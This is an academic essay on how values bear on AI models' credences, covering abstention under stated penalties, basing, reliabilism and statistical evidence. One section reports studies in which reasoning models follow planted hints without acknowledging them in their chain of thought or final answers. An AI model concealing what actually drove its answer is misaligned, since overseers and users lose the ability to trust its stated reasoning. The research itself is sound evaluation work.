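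In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it 99.9% likely that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A vet vaccinating a pet monkey might require 99%, while a doctor vaccinating a child might require 99.99%. Accepting the hypothesis would mislead the doctor, and rejecting it would mislead the vet. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist give both of them the probability or make a separate decision for each.

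Rudner had already considered the proposal that scientists should report only probabilities. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypothesis, including one about probabilities. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view.

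Rudner's answer applies better to people who publish probabilities than to credences themselves. A classifier can output 0.3 without judging that 0.3 is the right number, just as a person can be fairly confident of rain without having an opinion about their own confidence. But a hospital that displays the 0.3 has decided to trust the model. If the developers tested it on 1,000 patients and found a small calibration error, someone had to decide that the sample was large enough and the error small enough. Those decisions depend on how a misleading score could harm a patient.

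The philosopher Justin Biddle extends the argument to machine learning in *On Predicting Recidivism* (2020). Biddle argues that designing software to estimate whether defendants will reoffend involves trade-offs that reflect people's values. For example, developers have to choose which records to train on, whether to count a rearrest as reoffending, and when the errors are small enough for courts to rely on the program. These judgements help determine which model gets built and what evidence it uses, but they are no reason to raise or lower its estimate for a particular defendant.

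Some design choices build the stakes into the estimate. Suppose developers make each infected patient count nine times in training because missing an infection does nine times as much harm as treating someone needlessly. For patients with a true risk of *p*, the output that scores best in training is then 9*p*/(1 + 8*p*), so a patient with a 10% risk gets an output of 0.5. Doctors who treat everyone above 0.5 will make the right decisions. But doctors who take the output for a probability and apply their usual 10% threshold will count the harm of a missed infection twice, and will treat everyone with a true risk above about 1.2%.

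### Three kinds of encroachment

*Pragmatic encroachment* is the view that practical considerations can affect whether a belief is justified or amounts to knowledge. *Moral encroachment* is the same view about moral considerations. In *Morality Does Not Encroach*, Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024) reject moral encroachment and doubt pragmatic encroachment, but they set out a common argument for pragmatic encroachment. Suppose someone has read on a bank's website that it will be open tomorrow. We would normally say that they know this. Now suppose they can bet their livelihood on it. They shouldn't take the bet, but if people should always do what they know will turn out best, then they no longer know that the bank will be open.

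The philosopher Stewart Cohen rejects the principle that links knowledge to action, holding that a person can know something without being in a position to use it as a reason for acting. The puzzle is easier to resolve for credences than for knowledge, because a credence of 0.99 that the bank will be open justifies a small bet but not a ruinous one, and it stays at 0.99 when the larger bet is offered.

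Ma and Valton draw on work by Alex Worsnip and Jie Gao to distinguish three ways the stakes could affect a belief. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.97 that a patient has no infection.

| View | What happens when the patient is about to have a transplant |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The credence stays at 0.97, but this is no longer enough to justify the belief that she has no infection |
| Reasons | The danger to her is itself a reason against the belief, alongside the evidence |
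| Credal | The credence itself changes, perhaps to 0.9 |

The threshold view matters for a language model that says flatly, "You don't have an infection", because the developers must decide how high its credence should be before it says so. An evidentialist can accept such a threshold as a rule about what to say. The view makes no difference to a model that outputs only probabilities.

The reasons view does not easily explain why a reason to avoid a belief should make the belief unjustified. Goodsell and Hawthorne imagine that an evil psychologist has rigged a nuclear bomb to explode if you believe that the psychologist owns an even number of cars. You should do whatever it takes to avoid believing this. But if you believe it anyway, because a usually honest friend told you so, the belief could still be well supported.

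Only the credal view directly conflicts with the evidential standard for credences. Fritz and Jackson (2020) point out in *Belief, credence, and moral encroachment* that Gao's version describes how stakes affect people's credences. Showing that people become less confident when more is at stake would not show that a model should.

### The cancer and flu example

Ma and Valton's main example of encroachment on an AI system's beliefs is a medical program that estimates whether a patient has a life-threatening form of prostate cancer. They find it intuitive that this program should require more or stronger evidence than one that does the same for flu. They also think a program that decides on treatment by itself should meet a stricter standard than one that advises doctors, and that an online symptom checker can meet a laxer one. They favour the threshold view but don't commit to it.

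In Ma and Valton's illustration, one program reviews symptoms and puts the probability of flu at 75%, and another uses a blood test and puts the probability of prostate cancer at 75%. The flu program stops there because little is at stake, while the cancer program goes on to use a scan and then a biopsy. Ma and Valton represent the cancer program's growing confidence as a distribution that narrows around 75%, though they acknowledge that new tests would normally move the estimate as well.

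This example supports more testing, but not a change in credence. Suppose doctors have a credence of 0.75 in each diagnosis and would treat both patients without further tests. Needless flu treatment does 1 unit of harm, and needless cancer surgery does 40. A perfect test would prevent needless treatment in a quarter of cases, so its expected benefit is 0.25 units for flu and 10 for cancer. If the test itself does 1 unit of harm, only the cancer patient should have it.

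The narrower distribution doesn't change this. It could represent better knowledge of how often cancer occurs in similar patients, which is the weight of evidence that Keynes described. But if no more tests are possible, the expected harm of surgery for this patient depends only on the 0.75 probability. A biopsy that left the probability at 0.75 would have been almost useless, since its purpose is to find out whether this patient has cancer.

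Ma and Valton could reply that they are asking whether the program ought to form or output a belief at all, and that the stakes clearly bear on this. Holding a belief can be hard to separate from being ready to act on it in a person, but software can easily separate them. For example, the program can compute a credence of 0.75 after the blood test and use it to order a scan, while the hospital withholds the figure from the patient until the biopsy.

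Ma and Valton also suggest that encroachment might have made COMPAS's risk scores less biased and possibly more accurate. It could do so by making developers collect better evidence about each defendant. But lowering a score because a long sentence would be harmful would make the score more accurate only if it had been too high.

### Could morality change a credence?

Most defenders of moral encroachment apply it to beliefs but not to credences. Fritz and Jackson describe a shipbuilder who sends passengers to sea when her evidence makes it only 85% likely that the ship is seaworthy. On a moderate version of the view, the wrongness of sending the ship helps explain why she cannot rationally believe it is seaworthy. Her credence can remain 0.85, and that credence is reason enough to keep the ship in port.

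The more radical version says that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, whatever anyone does with it, and that such a belief is therefore irrational. Fritz and Jackson argue that anyone who accepts this version should extend it to credences. Suppose someone concludes from a stranger's race that he is a waiter. If this belief wrongs the stranger, "I didn't believe it, I was only 90% confident" would be a poor defence. It is also hard to see why believing "he is probably a waiter" would be wrong if having a high credence that he is a waiter were not. They leave open whether to accept the radical view for both beliefs and credences or reject it for both, but they see more reason to reject it.

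Goodsell and Hawthorne also argue that any significant moral effect on belief would show up in credences, and that even a small effect there conflicts with widely accepted constraints such as the laws of probability. Suppose a lender knows that exactly 20 of 100 past borrowers from one neighbourhood defaulted, but not which ones. If nothing else distinguishes the borrowers, the lender's credence that any given one defaulted should be 0.2. If morality required a more charitable credence of 0.1 for each, the lender's credences would imply an expected total of 10 defaults, although the lender is certain that there were 20.

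Someone with these credences is open to a Dutch book. They would regard 10 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if a particular borrower defaults. If they sold one ticket for each borrower, they would collect $10 and pay out $20. Lowering the credence for only one borrower avoids this loss only if the lender becomes slightly more suspicious of the other 99, for reasons that have nothing to do with them. Mark Schroeder, who defends moral encroachment on belief, has objected that extending it to credences would expose people to Dutch books, though Fritz and Jackson note that he thinks encroachment on belief may do so too.

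Fritz and Jackson mention three replies a defender could give, one of which is to set aside the morally objectionable evidence and adopt the credence that the rest supports. If 10% of all borrowers default, a lender who ignores both the neighbourhood and the known total of 20 can coherently give each person 0.1. Developers do something similar when they leave race out of a model's inputs. This reply is the most promising for AI, but the moral judgement then determines which evidence the model receives, though the model's credences can still match that evidence.

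Another response is that such cases are dilemmas in which no credence is rational. This gives a developer no guidance, because the model still has to output something or abstain. The remaining option is an imprecise credence, such as a range from 0.1 to 0.3 for each borrower. This can be coherent, because the range can represent many ways of distributing the 20 defaults among the borrowers. But it includes 0.3, which is less charitable to each borrower than the original 0.2.

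Letting stakes change credences would also bring back the conflict between the doctor and the vet in Jeffrey's example. They have the same evidence about the vaccine but different stakes, so a model that served both would need two credences in the same hypothesis. If stakes don't affect the credence, the model can give both the same one.

### When to answer and when to abstain

For a language model, the simplest decision that depends on stakes is whether to answer a question or say "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A model with a credence of *p* in its answer expects

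*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

from giving it. This is above zero when *p* is greater than

*t* = *L* / (1 + *L*).

Suppose the model's credence is 0.8.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 | Abstain |

The model should answer when the penalty is 3 and abstain when it is 9, with the same credence both times.

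The same rule can take other forms. Kalai and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for abstaining. They use this form because they find its threshold easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should guess only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. It adds that the rule creates an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model knows how likely it is to be right.

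Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an *open rubric*. The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the question, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing a lift's weight limit. An open rubric removes the need to guess the penalty and lets researchers test whether a model abstains more when the penalty is higher.

### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

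Some of the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested responded to a stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of early 2026 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 4,326 short factual questions. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Stating a penalty of 1 also improved their scores (for example, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4).

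With penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. It helped to have each model answer twice, judge whether the two answers agreed, and abstain if they did not. With a penalty of 1, this consistency check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. On ordinary accuracy, with no rubric stated, it lowered the score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who cares only about accuracy would have no reason to adopt it.

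A model can get a negative score because it overestimates its chance of being right, or because it estimates that chance well but ignores the penalty. To distinguish these causes, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked models for their confidence and compared it with their choices. Their test, RiskEval, used penalties of up to 100 on school mathematics, graduate-level science and the very hard Humanity's Last Exam.

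The models almost never abstained, even when a penalty of 100 meant they should answer only if more than 99% sure. On the hardest exam, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% when penalties were 10 or more, although answering required at least 91%. Only 26% of its decisions matched what its stated confidence implied. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

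Stated confidence also stayed nearly constant as the penalty rose. A higher penalty for error is not evidence that an answer is wrong, so by the evidential standard the models were right not to change their stated confidence, though they should not have kept answering. The paper's abstract instead presents the constant confidence as a failure to account for the penalty.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found much the same with 11 leading models and penalties from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Kalai and colleagues, though the models, questions and prompts all differed.

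#### Wording and stakes

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, shows how much a prompt's wording can affect how often models abstain. Moon tested 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts stated the rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues, with and without a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 0.75, adding this line raised average abstention on 500 questions from 20% to 91%.

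With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, when it should have raised abstention or left it unchanged. A model that follows the rule and has fixed credences never answers a question at a high threshold after declining it at a lower one. Across five thresholds, the checkpoints broke this requirement on 13.5% of questions on average, and one checkpoint broke it on 40%.

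The small change under the "I abstain" format is weaker evidence, because abstention was already 93% at a threshold of 0.5 and had little room to rise. Models whose credence was below 0.5 for almost every answer would have behaved the same way. Moon therefore ran a test that did not require a model to estimate its own chances of being right. The prompt stated the probability that a proposed answer was right, and the model chose whether to give that answer or abstain. If the probability is 70%, for example, the model should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. The checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

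Two larger open models did better on this test. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31. But under the "I abstain" format, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention on their own answers by only about three points. Moon's results don't extend to leading models, but they show why a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is weighing the stakes.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining as well as the penalty for error. Their prompts also asked for the model's confidence and told it to be truthful, humble and careful about evidence. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4, so a model should answer only if its credence is above 0.7. The researchers then made the model guess on the questions it had skipped, to check whether it had abstained on the right ones.

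In a test of extreme payoffs, raising the penalty for error from 1 to 100 hardly changed GPT-5 mini's behaviour. The confidence needed to justify answering rose from 0.7 to 0.994, but the share of wrong answers the model withheld went from 48% to 47%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 had a much larger effect, and the model withheld 78% of its wrong answers. It should have abstained every time, because no answer could earn more than 1 point, but it still gave 68% of its correct answers. The model responded to the payoffs without calculating which choice was better.

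The full prompt did improve which answers the models withheld. With it, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Without the payoffs, it answered 76%, and 43% were wrong. Without the request for confidence, it answered only 25% and withheld many right answers. A prompt can therefore make a model more careful even if the model doesn't follow the stated rule.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

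A developer can instead obtain a probability from the model and have ordinary software compare it with the threshold. Wang and colleagues did this with the models' stated confidence. On the hardest exam, with penalties of 10 or more, doing so raised GPT-5-mini's score (adjusted for the size of the penalty) from −0.54 to −0.09 and GPT-5-nano's from −0.69 to almost zero. All ten models still scored below zero because their stated confidence was too high, so the software accepted too many wrong answers even though it applied the correct rule.

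Moon used P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, and recalibrated it on questions with known answers. The table compares applying an external threshold to this probability with using the "I abstain" prompt, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. Each score is the method's gain over never answering, when abstaining earns *t* points.

| Threshold *t* | Answered: prompt | Answered: external | Gain: prompt | Gain: external |
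|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

The external threshold guarantees that a system never answers more questions when errors are penalized more heavily. It was clearly better at a threshold of 0.5, but the difference at 0.75 was too small to distinguish from chance. It also depended on good calibration data. When Moon recalibrated the probabilities on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another about less well-known subjects, the external threshold at 0.75 did worse than never answering.

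Training can also make a model more cautious. Mohamadi and colleagues included the penalty in the reward for reinforcement learning. On difficult mathematics problems, a small model trained with no penalty got 11.4% wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 10, it got 2.75% wrong and abstained on 34%. At nonzero penalties, models trained this way also scored better than a model that was trained to state its confidence and used with an external threshold.

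The drawback is that each model's level of caution suits only one penalty. On logic puzzles, the model trained without a penalty scored 0.84 when there was no penalty for errors but −2.36 when the penalty was 20 points per error. A single model trained to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt did so only weakly. When Moon trained a model on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, it answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the laxer threshold of 0.3, which it had not seen in training. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but this rose to over 90% when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words".

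The external threshold follows Jeffrey's proposal to report a probability and let each user decide. A model that abstains according to a stated penalty follows his alternative, which is to make a separate decision for each user. The external threshold is easier to check because a hospital can test the probabilities against outcomes. The hospital can also change the penalty without retraining the model. If a single penalty is known and unlikely to change, a model trained for it may perform better.

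Either way, someone has to choose the penalty *L* for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state one, and note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking requires only that *L* be greater than zero, so the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 1. A developer who sets a default threshold for questions about medicines or lift capacities has to decide how bad a wrong answer would be, which is the judgement Rudner said scientists could not avoid.

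## Can a model have reasons for a credence?

At the clinic where 1% of feverish patients have an infection, a positive blood test supports a credence of about 15% that the patient is infected. Suppose a classifier gives a patient with a positive test 15%, but only because her record number starts with a 7. It would have given her the same figure after a negative test. The credence fits her evidence by luck, and a doctor who knew this would not rely on it.

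This credence lacks *basing*, the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. Someone can have good reasons for a belief without holding it for those reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, philosophers generally think a justified belief must be based on a reason, but they disagree about what basing requires. Causal accounts require the reason to cause the belief in the right way, while doxastic accounts require the believer to think the reason is a good one.

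Keith Lehrer challenged causal accounts with the example of a superstitious lawyer who finds a complicated but sound argument that his client is innocent. Strong emotions prevent the argument from convincing him, and he believes its conclusion only because of a card reading. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because the cards alone produce the belief. A language model could be in a similar position if it writes a sound argument for a reported credence that has some other cause.

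### Inputs that move the number

Causal accounts are the easiest to apply to a model. On Kevin McCain's version, roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second in a regular way. Researchers can change the patient's test result from positive to negative and keep everything else the same. If the credence is based on the test result, it should fall from 15% to about 0.1%. Changing the record number should have no effect.

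Removing one input at a time can miss a reason when the model has several. If two blood tests nearly always agree, removing either result may leave the credence unchanged even though the model uses both. Researchers therefore need to remove inputs in combination as well. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes tests with conflicting cues, such as a film review that praises the story but not the acting. Removing one cue changed the answer in only 28% to 35% of cases for three models. In the other cases, the models may have ignored the cue, or other cues may have outweighed it.

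A cause of a belief can also fail to be a reason for it. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, you see Sylvia, drop your tea in surprise, scald your leg and come to believe that your leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia caused the belief, but it isn't your reason for it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* reports a similar case. Researchers copied a model's internal state from just after a low-confidence answer and inserted it after a high-confidence answer to a different question. The model's stated confidence fell, although the second question and its answer hadn't changed.

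McCain excludes such cases by counting only direct causes as reasons. This restriction doesn't suit a neural network, where the blood test affects the output only through many layers of computation, unless one treats the whole network as a single step. John Turri's account is easier to adapt. It requires the reason to cause the belief through one of the believer's cognitive traits, such as a habit of reasoning. For a classifier, the equivalent would be a stable, learned response to blood tests, which researchers can measure across many patients.

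A learned response can still be a bad one. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients who are too ill to walk. A classifier might learn to assign a higher risk of infection to images from that machine, whatever the patient's lungs look like. The causal test would correctly identify the machine as a basis for the credence. Whether it is a good basis depends on how strongly the machine's use indicates infection, which could be different at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone.

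### Reasoning that the model writes out

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, in a text called a *chain of thought*. A model might write that infected patients test positive more often, that infections are rare, and that the risk is therefore 15%. This resembles basing as the doxastic account describes it, because the model identifies its reasons and presents them as good ones. Readers can also check the argument. The reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what determined the answer.

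Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They add a line such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)" to a question that the model would otherwise answer differently. If the model switches to A, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning acknowledges this. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models acknowledged such hints less than 20% of the time.

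Later figures vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that 12 reasoning models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 influenced answers, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports far lower rates for small models. A misleading cue made them choose the wrong option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but three of the four credited the cue in under 2% of their explanations.

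The answer a user sees can be less informative than the model's full reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), models mentioned a hint in their reasoning in 87.9% of the 10,506 cases where it influenced them, but in their final answer in only 32.9%. The 87.9% is a generous estimate of how often they admitted following the hint, because it comes from a keyword search, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it.

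The broadest of these tests covered thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. An automated system at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the experiments, which humans had designed, in 2026. Every model followed some of the hints, although Anthropic had reported that some newer Claude models hardly used such hints, which would have made the test uninformative. All thirty were more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a correct one, with a median gap of about 34 points. The gap was still 19 points after the researchers left out questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without help. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints comparatively often and rarely acknowledged them.

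These rates depend on who judges the reasoning. When Redwood Research gave the same transcripts to two Claude models, the older one classed far fewer as faithful, and there were no independent labels to check which was right. For many of the newest models, developers also publish only a summary of the reasoning, so an acknowledgement missing from the summary may still appear in the full reasoning.

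*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes another reply to Zaman and Srivastava, that reasoning which leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. This is a fair defence when the hint was one influence among many, but it is less convincing when the hint changed the answer, because a reader who checks only the stated reasons will miss the decisive one.

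#### Does the answer depend on the text?

Jia and Mu tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They took problems that a small model, Gemma 2 9B, had solved correctly, inserted an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on knowledge questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. Only the mathematics errors were numerical, which could explain part of the difference, though numerical errors in a harder arithmetic task led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

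A model that ignores a planted error may still be reasoning faithfully, because the original question contains the right numbers and returning to them is a good response to the evidence. Even so, the results suggest that a model's written steps matter more when it cannot solve the problem without them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites similar findings and a study in which models kept writing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

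A model's stated reasoning sometimes conflicts with its answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines models that state a wrong answer under pressure even though their reasoning still reaches the right one. The stated reasons cannot be the basis of the wrong answer, since they support a different one.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) concludes from mismatches between models' explanations and actions that their outputs systematically lack proper basing. This conclusion is too strong if basing is causal. A person who recognises a face may explain poorly how they did it, but their belief can still be based on what they saw.

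A better approach is to check the written reasons against the causal ones. *Position* (2026) describes a test in which researchers change whatever the model called decisive in its reasoning and see whether its behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. If the model writes that the positive blood test raised the risk to 15%, researchers can change the result to negative and see whether the credence falls to about 0.1%. The size of the change in credence matters because a model could list all the factors that influenced its credence and still misdescribe how much each one affected it.

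### A reliable process

*Reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can give reasons. This view is attractive for opaque models because nobody can follow the billions of calculations behind a language model's answer. If trusting an answer required following them, people could learn almost nothing from these models.

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made this case for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). In their view, people can be justified in believing an opaque simulation's results if they have good grounds for thinking it reliable. These grounds can include checks of the program, comparisons of its results with measurements, tests of whether the results hold when its assumptions change, its past successes and failures, and expert judgement. *Beyond transparency* (2025) applies the same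 view to algorithms. It contrasts this with the internalist position that a user is justified only if someone shows how the algorithm reached its output and the user has reason to accept that account.

Reliability has to be defined differently for credences, because a credence of 15% is neither true nor false. Weng Hong Tang's reliabilist theory connects justified credence to calibration. *Justifying our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (2023) adapts this theory to users' credences about AI systems. On this account, a user's credence that a system is trustworthy is justified if it comes from a method of assessment that tends to match systems' actual trustworthiness.

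Calibration alone is too weak a test of a model's own credences, since a model can be calibrated without being informative. A reliabilist can require both calibration and informativeness, but must then specify which process to assess. This is the reference class problem again, because the same classifier may be reliable for adults but not for children.

Internalists object that a reliable process doesn't justify a belief if the believer has no reason to think the process is reliable. Laurence BonJour imagined a man with a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. The man finds himself believing that the president is in New York. His belief is true and reliably formed, but he seems irrational to hold it. A doctor who trusted an untested model that happened to be reliable would be in a similar position.

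Testing the model largely answers this objection. Once the hospital has compared the model's predictions with thousands of outcomes, the doctor can state a reason for trusting them. But this is her reason for trusting an estimate, and the model may have produced it for a different reason. The difference matters when a patient is unusual. If the patient takes a medicine that often causes false positives on the blood test, the doctor needs to know whether the model's estimate depends on that test, and she can't learn that from the model's overall record.

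When no outcomes are available, researchers can test only how a model behaves. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes certificates that show whether a recommendation has support in the user's situation, and whether that support holds when the details are refined or changed. If it does, the recommendation is less likely to depend on incidental wording, though it could still be consistently wrong.

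### Evidence about a crowd

Even a reliable prediction may seem the wrong kind of reason for a judgement about one person. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) gives the example of a concert where 99% of the audience did not buy a ticket. You bought one, but the state prosecutes you because, statistically, you probably didn't. Most people think this evidence is too weak to hold you liable. Yet courts accept eyewitness testimony, which may be right only 95% of the time.

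Philosophers have offered several explanations. One is that the statistic isn't *sensitive* to what you did. It would be the same whether or not you had paid, whereas a witness who watched you buy a ticket would probably not have accused you. Martin Smith argues that a witness's mistake would need an explanation, such as bad light or a lie, but your having paid would not, because the statistic already implied that some people did. Geddes adds that people have little incentive to obey the law if courts punish them for what others did.

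Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, argues that algorithmic predictions share this defect. A lender should approve applicants who will repay, and they deserve the loan because they will repay, not because they are likely to. Holm infers that the lender must be justified in believing that an applicant will repay. But a score of 9 out of 10 means only that nine in ten people with the same recorded features repaid. This is purely statistical evidence, which does not justify a belief about an individual, so the lender should not rely on the score alone.

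Holm's second step draws on Lara Buchak's account of blame. Suppose someone stole your phone when only Jake and Barbara were in the room, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. Your credence that Jake took it might be about 91%, but it would be wrong to blame him, or to give him 91% of the blame. How much blame a thief deserves depends on how bad the theft was, and blaming anyone requires believing they did it.

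#### The cost of refusing statistics

David Enoch and colleagues object that relying on evidence philosophers consider better may lead to worse decisions. They ask whether you would want your children to live under a legal system that convicts only on such evidence or one that uses any informative evidence and convicts fewer innocent people. They expect you to choose the second. The same objection applies to lending. If a model makes the wrong decision about 10% of applicants and loan officers about 15%, refusing to use the model means 50 more mistakes for every 1,000 applicants.

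The concert case shows why a method can't be judged by its total number of mistakes alone. Suppose 990 of 1,000 people did not pay. A court that held everyone liable would make only ten mistakes, while one that relied on a witness who was right 95% of the time would make about 50. But the first court would hold all ten people who had paid liable, while each of them would have only a 5% chance of being held liable by the second. The objection by Enoch and colleagues is strongest when the statistical method also protects the innocent better, which it does not do here.

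Holm accepts that accuracy matters. He concludes that the defect in statistical evidence is a reason not to rely on it alone, but that other considerations can outweigh this reason. Anyone who uses such predictions should therefore explain why the benefits justify using them. For example, he wants to allow automated screening of diabetic patients for an eye disease that can cause blindness.

Holm's argument has two weaknesses in medical cases like this. First, it treats a score from a photograph of the patient's retina as purely statistical, but the disease changes the retina. The photograph would probably look different if the patient were healthy, whereas the share of non-payers at a concert would be much the same whether or not a particular person had paid. A prediction from someone's age and neighbourhood is much closer to the concert case. Second, the argument requires belief. In Holm's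 example, a patient with a 20% risk does not get a specialist examination. Yet a 20% risk of a blinding disease is a good reason to examine someone, even if the doctor doesn't believe that the patient has it.

The argument also does not change what your credence should be. If you know only that 99% of the audience did not pay, your credence that a particular person did not pay should be 0.99. The dispute is about what this credence permits, such as blaming the person or asserting flatly that they did not pay. A language model takes this disputed step when it turns a high credence into a plain accusation.

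### When a model rejects its own conclusion

A model can also receive evidence about its own reasoning. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli 2026) gives as its main example an AI agent that examines some software and correctly infers that attackers could exploit it. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't find a specific error. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, which is mistaken, but the agent keeps its conclusion. Philosophers call this *epistemic akrasia*, which means believing something while also believing that one isn't justified in believing it.

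The software's code is first-order evidence, because it bears directly on whether attackers could exploit the software. The warning is *higher-order evidence*, which concerns whether the agent's reasoning is reliable. Philosophers disagree about what to do when the two conflict.

| View | What the agent should do after the misleading warning |
|---|---|
| Defeat | Give up the conclusion, because the warning has removed its justification |
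| Right reason | Keep the conclusion and reject the judgement that it is unjustified |
| Level-splitting | It may keep both, because the code supports one and the warning supports the other |

Defenders of the defeat view point out that an agent that keeps both beliefs could infer that its evidence is misleading this time. It could then dismiss every criticism of its conclusion by appealing to that same conclusion.

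A developer might avoid the dispute by adopting a *veto*, a rule under which the agent withdraws any conclusion that fails its self-assessment. Even if the rule is sometimes wrong, it seems the best policy for an agent that can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who defends level-splitting, similarly criticises people who ignore such warnings, because to do better they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to detect.

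Agolli replies that an AI agent might have this sensitivity. An internal signal could track whether the agent's reasoning was sound and influence which conclusions it keeps, even if the agent couldn't use that signal when assessing itself. Agolli cites a study in which a probe separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for the model's own judgement.

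#### A thousand warnings

Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that have received a warning, of which 100 rest on sound reasoning and 900 do not. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point, keeping an unsound one loses a point, and dropping a conclusion earns nothing. An agent that drops them all scores 0, and one that keeps them all scores −800.

Now suppose an internal signal is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the unsound ones. The agent keeps a conclusion whenever the signal is present. Its self-assessment can't use the signal, but it has its own check and approves a conclusion only when that check is favourable.

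| Signal | Self-assessment's check | Sound | Unsound | Agent's decision | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Keep | Approves |
| Present | Unfavourable | 57 | 44 | Keep | Rejects |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Drop | Approves |
| Absent | Unfavourable | 3 | 836 | Drop | Rejects |

The agent keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 unsound ones, for a score of 50. A veto would also remove the 101 conclusions in the second row and lower the score to 37. The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases but wrong in 57 of the 101 where the veto would overrule the agent. It is less reliable in those cases because the signal has already removed most of the unsound conclusions.

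The self-assessment is still useful for deciding which conclusions to check. Suppose the agent loses 0.2 points each time it checks a conclusion before reporting it, and the check always reveals whether the reasoning is sound. Reporting all 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would earn 13 points, while checking them first would earn 36.8. The 39 approved conclusions are so rarely unsound that checking them would lose more points than it saved.

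Agolli also argues that conflict alone can't show which side to correct. Two groups of agents could each keep 140 of 1,000 conclusions even though their self-assessments reject all 140. If 95 of the 140 are sound in the first group and only 45 in the second, letting the self-assessments veto conclusions would lower the first group's score by 50 points and raise the second's by 50, though the pattern of conflict is the same in both. Rewarding agents for agreeing with their self-assessments is no better, because an agent could get the reward by approving everything it keeps.

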